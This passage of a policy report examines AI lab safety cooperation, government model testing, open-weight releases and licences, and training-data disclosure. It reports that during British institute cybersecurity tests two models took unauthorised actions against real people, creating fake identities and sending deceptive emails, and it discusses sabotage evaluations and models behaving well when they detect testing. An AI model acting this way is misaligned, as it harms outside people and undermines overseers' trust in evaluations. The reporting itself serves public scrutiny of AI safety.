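On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared the work to the way airlines help each other on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives few details of the work. The same day, OpenAI said the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI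 standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that talks about such a body had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information on 24 September, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They modelled the body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it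 is, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The labs' body would have no regulator above it, and its founders have not set out its enforcement powers.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting, gives the fullest list of tasks for the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. They include support for third-party tests before release, rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accreditation for auditors, and guidance on how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group has not decided who may join, whether the body would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members think has too few resources. The first assessments would probably leave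 out Meta and many open-weight developers, though the body's own benchmarks could cover them later. Some people in the industry worry that those benchmarks will keep competitors out.

These are all rules, and it is unclear whether the three labs are also doing research together. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have announced a launch, a standard or a joint test result. The September 2026 accord, which also provides for auditors, may take over some of that work.

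Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently thought otherwise and proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Both positions are reasonable if the labs only exchange test methods and incident reports. But Amodei had also urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down. A company can slow down alone without legal trouble, but three competitors that agreed to do so together would need more legal assurance than Lehane's view that no waiver is necessary.

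### Testing by the American and British governments

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the 2024 terms are no longer a reliable guide to the companies' obligations.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also let the government assess models again after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The government does not get a veto over releases. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when a model comes out.

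In return, the lab gets testers who may know things it does not, such as classified details of weapons or cyberattacks. Another benefit, according to OpenAI's report on the 2025 exercise, is that bodies like CAISI and its British counterpart can build the standard testing tools that individual labs lack. The lab can also tell customers and legislators that the government has examined its model.

The public gets much less information. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, but the terms announced since then do not seem to require publication.

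Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from some of the same labs. The detailed terms of its access do not seem to be public, but it has been frank about at least one bad result. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards.

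The institute replayed the scenario for its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In this case, at least, outsiders can compare the tester's account with the developer's.

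### What the 2026 executive order changed

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order seems to have left CAISI's agreements in place and added a second route to government testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

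Under the new route, officials must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, Alston & Bird notes. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", chosen organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but it makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, in a clause quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026).

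Thirty days is short because the administration did not want to slow the industry. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May over an earlier version of the text, and PBS quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

The details came in August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed at the White House to a framework that the administration does not plan to publish. According to Nolan, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch instead of early checkpoints, and several officials share the review instead of one agency. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to fix any problems. The framework also reportedly limits how the developer's own employees can use the model during the review, which would seriously hinder a lab that relies on its best model for its own research. Such a restriction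 on what a lab does before release is unusual among these arrangements.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That spares their developers some trouble, but smaller labs worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". People with quite different politics criticize the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argues that rules only the companies can read will not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, who thinks the rules are too burdensome, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

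### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that were allegedly distilling American models. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts.

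This is a favourable case for reciprocity because every member suffers from the same copying, and a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how anyone's model works. The companies also present copying as a safety problem, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. They would be less willing to share flaws in their own models, which rivals could mention to customers. The account of the sharing comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell how much each company contributes.

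### Outside researchers

Most academics have no agreement with a lab and instead buy an account or apply to a programme the lab runs. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed researchers who had dealt with such programmes. The developers chose which applicants to admit, so they could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

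Some developers subsidised researchers' API use, which helps because large experiments are expensive. But a researcher who probes a model for weaknesses can look like an attacker, and developers could suspend the account under their terms of service. Few had a proper process for appealing suspensions. Their "safe harbours", or promises not to punish good-faith research, were too narrow to remove the legal risk. Most did not make clear when they had changed a model or its filters, so other teams might be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers could often send prompts and fine-tune a model, but the leading developers did not let them see the training data, and none shared information about how people used the models.

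Those findings date from August 2024, and individual programmes may have changed since. A larger budget would not solve the main problem, which is that a company selects its own examiners. Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent intermediary run the access programme instead. The EU already has something similar for very large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can request platform data to study systemic risks, and two groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft how the public uses its Copilot assistant. But the law covers AI only where it is part of such a platform, and it was written for data about users and content, which would not help someone who needs to study the model itself.

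### Turning a promise into milestones

A promise such as "We will collaborate on safety" is too vague for anyone to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies publish what they did, for example in a report six months later. A number alone is not enough. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to alignment research but named nobody outside the company to confirm it.

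Suppose two labs and a university agree to study how often each lab's next model sabotages a task while appearing to do it properly. The university writes 1,500 test scenarios and keeps them secret until the tests begin, so neither lab can train its model to pass.

| Date | Owner | Deliverable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Head of safety research, Lab A | A signed test plan that names the two unreleased models, the method, the safeguards to switch off, the network controls, and the only grounds for deleting text from the report | The plan is on the university's website, with a dated digital fingerprint of the secret scenarios |
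| 30 April 2027 | Head of safety research, Lab B | Results for all 1,500 scenarios on both models | The university holds the raw logs and publishes how many scenarios ran on each model |
| 30 June 2027 | The university's lead researcher | A public report with every result and each lab's planned fixes | Anyone can compare the report with the January plan, and the university lists each deletion and the ground for it |

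The number of scenarios in the second milestone matters because it determines how low a sabotage rate the team can claim. If a model sabotaged none of 1,500 independent scenarios, the team could say with 95% confidence that the true rate in such scenarios was below about 0.2% (the usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials). With only 150 scenarios, the same result would allow a rate of up to about 2%. A press release that said "we found no sabotage" would not show this difference.

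Each milestone has one owner, so nobody can blame a delay on the partnership as a whole. But the labs could insist on an easy method in January, or a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. No money is at stake, so if a lab missed its date, the university could do little more than announce it.

### Credibility without scrutiny

Critics of joint work say it lets a lab benefit from its partner's reputation. For example, the lab can advertise that a government institute tests its models while the public learns nothing about the results. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. Stan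 reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

Defenders can reply that limited access is often the only access available, and that joint work has found real faults. The 2025 exercise supports them, because each company had a rival's incentive to look for faults and published results that the other would not have chosen to publicize. The British institute also published an account of tests in which its own controls failed to protect outsiders.

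The reply is convincing for published work but much weaker for government evaluations that stay private. In those cases, the lab can announce that its model was evaluated, while everyone else has to trust that officials without a veto pressed for the necessary fixes. The reply may also not apply to the planned standards body. Rivalry gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to be candid about each other's models, but if they and Google write the standards together, all three will benefit from standards that their own models can pass.

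## Releasing models and code

When a lab publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the lab's permission. How much they can find out depends on what else the lab publishes.

### The parts of a release

Labs train a chatbot in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the lab teaches the base model to answer questions, use tools and refuse some requests. Each phase produces files and code that the lab can publish separately.

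| Part | With it, an outsider can | Without it, an outsider cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model on private machines, alter it, and keep using it after the lab shuts down its own service | Use the model except through the lab or its partners |
| Base model | Build a different assistant from the same starting point | Separate what the model learned in pre-training from what the lab taught it later |
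| Intermediate checkpoints | See when an ability or a memorised passage appeared | Study anything but the end result |
| Optimizer state (running averages that the training software keeps for each weight) | Resume training exactly where the lab stopped | Continue the run without a disturbance while the software rebuilds the averages |
| Architecture and inference code | Load the weights and get answers | Make any use of the weights, which are only a list of numbers |
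| Training code | Rerun the training, or check how the lab did it | Know which settings produced the model |
| Post-training recipe | Recreate the assistant's behaviour, or change one step and compare | Repeat the steps that taught the model to refuse |
| Evaluation code | Recompute the lab's test scores | Tell whether a different score comes from the model or from the way of testing it |

Checkpoints matter most to people who study where a model's behaviour comes from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on models that reply in the user's own variety of a language, used several generations of Olmo, a fully open model family from the Seattle nonprofit Ai2. The researchers could download the base model, a version after training on sample answers, another after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished assistant. Researchers can compare such versions to find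 the training stage at which a habit first appears.

Checkpoints from pre-training have similar uses. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, notes that researchers have relied on the checkpoints of Pythia, a 2023 model suite, to study how models memorise information and develop new abilities. Ai2's newer suite, Olmicro, includes every intermediate checkpoint and the full training state of five small base models.

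Labs seldom publish the optimizer state of a large model, and its size may be one reason. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter. At four bytes per number, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 2 × 4 × (2.8 × 10¹²) bytes, or 22.4 terabytes, for these numbers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with that many parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a download size of only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026).

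A training recipe is much less convenient without the model's weights, because anyone who wants to examine the model has to train it again. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) published the weights of 16 models, the only ones cleared for release. For another 48 training runs, it published only recipes and test outputs.

*Puro-2B* (2026) contrasts open-weight releases with "open-recipe" ones, which add the code, the configurations, and the data or a way to rebuild it. Even with the full recipe, often nobody outside a large company can afford to repeat the training run. The Puro-2B team kept its own model small enough to train on Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards for less than $5,090. Few readers could ever run the training code for a frontier model, so most would use it as evidence of what the lab did.

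### Two definitions of openness

Some developers call a model "open source" although its licence restricts what people may do with it. Osborne, Abdelmonsef and colleagues (2024) proposed the Model Openness Framework partly in response to this practice. The Open Source Initiative has its own standard, the Open Source AI Definition.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer has to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It may withhold data it cannot share, but it must describe where all the data came from and how it selected and processed them, and list the data that others can get, whether free or for a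 fee.

The Linux Foundation's framework grades releases by how much they contain. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) names 17 components and three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card (a summary of the dataset).
- Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and the supporting tools.
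- Class I, "Open Science Model", adds a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints with their optimizer states and logs.

Nearly every component needs a licence that allows any use. Datasets are the exception, since the framework accepts them under any licence or none.

The definitions differ most on data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition by describing the records thoroughly, but it could not reach Class I without publishing them. A Class II release includes its training code but may lack the detailed description of the data that the Initiative requires. In its own checklist, the Initiative suggests treating its requirements as a threshold across the range of classes.

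The Initiative's approach accommodates medicine and other fields where the data are private. But its test is hard to apply, because nobody can be sure that a description is good enough to build a substantially equivalent system until somebody has built one.

### Kimi K3 and SwaFlow under both definitions

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. A Tokyo team released SwaFlow, a suite of experimental language models, in November.

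| Component | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | Kimi K3 | SwaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Required | Class III | Yes, under Moonshot's own licence | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Final optimizer state | Optional | Class III, "when applicable" | No | Yes |
| Architecture and inference code | Required | Class III for architecture, Class II for inference code | Yes, under Moonshot's own licence | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
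| Training and post-training code | Required | Class II | Apparently not | Yes, with the configuration of every run |
| Evaluation code | Required | Class II | Apparently not | Yes |
| Training data | Detailed description | Data card for Class III, the data for Class I | Apparently neither | Yes, including the order in which the models read them |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Optional | Class I | No | Yes, 386 training states |
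| **Result** | | | Not open source AI, and in no class | Open source AI, and Class I if its documents also carry open licences |

Kimi K3 fails in the first row because its licence requires some companies to ask permission. Even with a permissive licence, the Initiative would still require the training code and data information, and the framework would require the optimizer state. The download is too small to include the optimizer state. It is 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, which leaves room only for compressed weights. Read strictly, the optimizer state requirement would keep most open-weight models out of even the lowest class, Class III, which makes that label less useful than it sounds. Moonshot does not overclaim, since, as Willison points out, it consistently calls the model "open weight" and not "open source".

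*SwaFlow* (2026) describes a much fuller release. Outsiders can resume training from any of the 386 training states that the team saved at regular intervals. The team trained the models on Dolma 3 Mix, a public dataset whose licence allows redistribution, so anyone can regenerate the text used in a particular training step. The team withheld the weights of some fine-tuning runs but published their configurations.

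Fully open models come mostly from universities and nonprofits, which have less to lose if a rival copies their work. The chipmaker AMD is an exception. It trained the model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) entirely on its own chips and published it with checkpoints from every major stage. AMD has its own motive for openness, since anyone who reproduces the work on AMD hardware helps to advertise that hardware.

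### What each licence lets a competitor do

Under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, a competitor can host the model, sell it, alter it and keep the changes secret, as long as it preserves the legal notices. LF AI & Data considers these licences better suited to software than to weights, for which it prefers a data licence. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) presents OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote to cover all the parts of an AI release.

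A use-restricted licence adds a list of forbidden purposes. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* lists the equivalent policy for Llama 4 under "Proprietary Free". A competitor may build a commercial product on such a model but has to monitor how its customers use it. The Llama 3.2 licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for a separate licence, but this affected only a handful of companies.

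Moonshot's cap is much lower. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page requires a company to get a separate agreement if it or an affiliate sells access to language models as a service and the whole group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A firm with $30 million in annual sales could therefore put Kimi K3 inside its accounting program without an agreement. If it then started renting out any language model through an API, even somebody else's, the wording seems to require an agreement before it uses Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose, including the accounting program. Purely internal use is exempt, so OpenAI or Google may study the model but would need an agreement to offer it to customers.

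The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers of Kimi K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Under a permissive licence they could have undercut Moonshot without permission, although one day's prices are weak evidence that the licence stopped them. Moonshot's previous licence, for Kimi K2 in 2025, only required large companies to display the model's name.

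A share-alike licence lets a competitor sell a modified model but requires it to release the modified version on the same terms. The Open Source Initiative accepts such clauses, but they do not apply to a competitor that sells only the model's answers.

### Lighter duties under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence does not have to document the model for the authorities or for companies that build on it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

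In September 2025, Osborne was still asking which licences qualify as open source under the Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly answer this by ruling out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate agreement for particular commercial uses. Kimi K3's licence would almost certainly not qualify. But the Act does not require training code or a description of the data as detailed as the Open Source Initiative's, so a model can count as open source under EU law and not under the Initiative's definition.

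Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Published weights can replace some of the documentation, but they don't prove that anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities or has a plan for dealing with an incident. One of the extra duties, protecting weights from theft, has little point for open models because their weights are already online.

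In practice, the exemption separates small open models from large ones. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, Instella-MoE, which uses 2.8 billion parameters per token, would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only after about 600 trillion tokens, an unrealistic amount for a model of its size. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 42 billion parameters per token for that model, which would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, an amount a large lab could plausibly use.

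### The dispute over safety

After releasing a model, a lab cannot withdraw it if it proves faulty. Nor can the lab count on the model's refusals, because further training can remove what post-training added. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This was reassuring about gpt-oss only because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, even without its refusals.

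Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on text about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

Open weights became a political issue in Washington in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. A year earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had called the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" (quoted in Interconnects' *The White House's plan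 for open models & AI research*).

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first version. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and the list grew to more than 200 names, but Anthropic did not sign.

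The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models carry risks too, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people look for faults and build safeguards, and defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, because they sell the chips or rent out the servers that run them.

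Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. In a reply on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

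The disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggested. It is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to a capable model. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a hole can often patch it within days. Amodei's example is biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Each example is persuasive in its own field, which suggests that a single rule for all open weights would be a mistake. The case for releasing a model is much stronger if it is good at finding software bugs and poor at virology than if the reverse is true.

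The events of 2026 only partly support the argument from wider testing. Closed models attacked real companies and people during safety tests, so the signatories are right that closed models are not safe by default. But Britain's AI Security Institute documented the worst of these attacks through access that the public did not have, so outsiders can evidently test a model thoroughly without a public release if the lab lets them.

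Open weights spread power only to people who can run them. Kimi K3 needs hardware that few organisations own, and Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting companies to make a deal with the company before offering the model. Smaller models spread more widely. For example, Meta reports that two high-end desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open.

### Staged release and vetted access

Some labs first offer a model on their own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3. Meta waited about two months with Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training in the meantime, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), though it also gave developers the tools to fine-tune the model further. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering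 with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Eleven days is long enough to notice crude faults and earn some exclusive revenue, but hardly long enough for independent testing. Even a longer wait would not show what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model. Customers using it on a lab's servers can attack it with clever prompts, but they usually cannot retrain it freely. The lab has to test retraining itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and its conclusion has to hold for years, because attackers' methods will improve while the published model remains available.

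Under vetted access, a lab gives the weights only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This suits safety researchers who need to alter a model, but it lets the lab choose who examines its work, and a single careless or disloyal recipient can make the weights public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was on a public file-sharing network about a week later.

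*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open Swiss model with much lighter access restrictions. Anyone can download the final models after accepting an acceptable-use policy. On a strict reading, that condition may conflict with the Open Source Initiative's rule that users need no permission, even though the developers publish far more than most labs. It is also easy to avoid, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has downloaded the models pass copies on. But the condition lets the developers contact the people who accepted the policy and send them a corrected version when they find a fault.

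## Releasing training data

Most labs that publish a model's weights don't release its training data. OpenAI released gpt-oss this way, and Moonshot apparently published nothing about the data behind Kimi K3. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on five questions about their data: its size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party had access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it from the description. The companies averaged 15%, together earning about ten of 65 possible points. They had also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

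Labs withhold training data partly because of ownership. A lab's engineers write its code and produce its weights, but other people wrote most of the training text, and some of them would object to its public release. Competition is another reason. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, suggests that developers are reluctant to admit how much they all rely on the same public web text. If that is right, the way a lab selects and combines its sources is a more valuable secret than the list of them.

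### What each form of disclosure allows

| What the lab publishes | Can outsiders rebuild the data? | Can they check for test questions? | Can they trace a copyrighted work or a person's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, by searching the text |
| A list of sources, with scripts that rebuild the corpus | Mostly, while the sources stay online | Yes, after rebuilding | Yes, after rebuilding |
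| A searchable index | No | Yes, if the wording matches | Yes, one query at a time |
| Statistics on languages and subjects | No | No | No |
| A narrative summary | No | No | Rarely, though it may name a dataset worth checking |

A source list can be short if the sources are public. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens from four public collections, with three extra filters, one of which drops any page that scored below 3 for educational value. It also mentions that near-copies shared by two of the web collections remain in the mix. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists each dataset's licence and its share of each training stage, but some of the data come under an Nvidia agreement that restricts their use.

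An index lets people search the data without downloading them. Ai2's OlmoTrace, for example, finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests a statistical method for finding such causes, and the researchers needed the text itself to do this. They had to remove duplicates first, because nobody has a good way to divide the credit among identical copies.

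### Dolma 3 from crawl to licence

Dolma 3 is the training corpus for Olmo 3, a generation of Ai2's fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents how Ai2 built the corpus. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web. Ai2 removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, and non-English text. It then deleted exact copies, near-copies (such as one article under two different headers), and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.

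| Stage for web pages | Documents left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | Not reported |
| Filtering by language, length and quality | 38.8 billion | About 37 trillion (estimate) |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | About 12 trillion (estimate) |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | About 9.5 trillion (estimate) |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 8.1 trillion |
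| Selection for the final mix | 3.2 billion | 4.5 trillion, including repeats |

Ai2 counted documents rather than tokens in the early stages, so the token estimates rely on assumptions. The last round of deduplication removed 14% of the text, which implies about 9.5 trillion tokens before that round. The two larger estimates assume that the deleted copies were of average length.

Ai2 gathered the second-largest source, academic PDFs, with its own crawler. The crawler does not bypass paywalls, and it follows robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. Text extraction and language checks reduced the 238 million PDFs to 160 million, deduplication to 156 million, a filter for personal information to 148 million, and quality checks to 108 million. The PDFs in the final pool contain 972 billion tokens. The whole pool, which also includes code, mathematics, scientific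 papers and encyclopedias, contains 9.31 trillion.

The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. Ai2 chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and predicting from their scores which mixture would work best. It kept about a third of the web pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. It repeated the code about three times on average, which raised it from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion. A list of sources would not reveal these choices, which would probably be more useful to a competitor than the list.

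Ai2 publishes the resulting collection under an open data licence that lets anyone redistribute it with credit. The licence covers Ai2's rights in the collection, but it can't give anyone permission to republish a newspaper article in it, because Ai2 does not own the article.

### Copyright, privacy and contracts

Training on a text and publishing it are separate acts in copyright law. A court might excuse a lab for copying books privately but still object if the lab offered them for download. A lab can avoid this problem by using only text that is free to share. Common Corpus, the collection used in *Under the Influence*, contains 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. That is about a third the size of Dolma 3's mix, and a lab that relied on it would give up most books and journalism from recent years.

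Privacy law is another obstacle. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that Europe's data protection authorities published draft guidelines in July 2026 confirming that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to web scraping for generative AI. The GDPR gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their data deleted, but a lab can't delete copies that others have downloaded. Ai2's filter for PDFs shows how hard it is to remove personal data before release. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, so the team had to ask whether each type of document was meant for the public. The team used one AI model to look for personal information on the first page and another to classify the document from its first 5,000 characters, so the filter could miss sensitive information later in the document.

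Contracts usually prevent a lab from publishing data it has licensed. A news archive that sells access to its articles, for example, would have little left to sell if a customer put them online.

Labs also have reason to fear that even a list of sources could be used against them in a lawsuit. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one source of training data. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

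The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the case's questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them, and he thinks that training involves copying but appears to think that the EU's exception for text and data mining covers it. His opinion does not bind the court.

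American courts ask whether the copying was fair use, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) summarises the rulings. In June 2025, two California judges found fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in Meta's case wrote that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI is fair use.

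The judge in Anthropic's case ruled that the company could train on books but had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books, which an honest source list would reveal. Labs with the most doubtful sources therefore have the strongest incentive to say little about them.

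Courts can make companies answer questions about training data they have kept secret. In one hearing, a Google DeepMind executive testified about publishers who had opted out of AI training. According to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, the opt-outs had removed 80 billion tokens from DeepMind's training data, but Google's search division could still train on the same content.

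### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must fill in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, are typical of the largest labs' summaries.

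| Subject | What the template requires | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of content | Top band for text, images, audio and video | Top band for text and images |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a description of the rest | Common Crawl; the rest by type | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
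| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and the type of content | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes, text and images |
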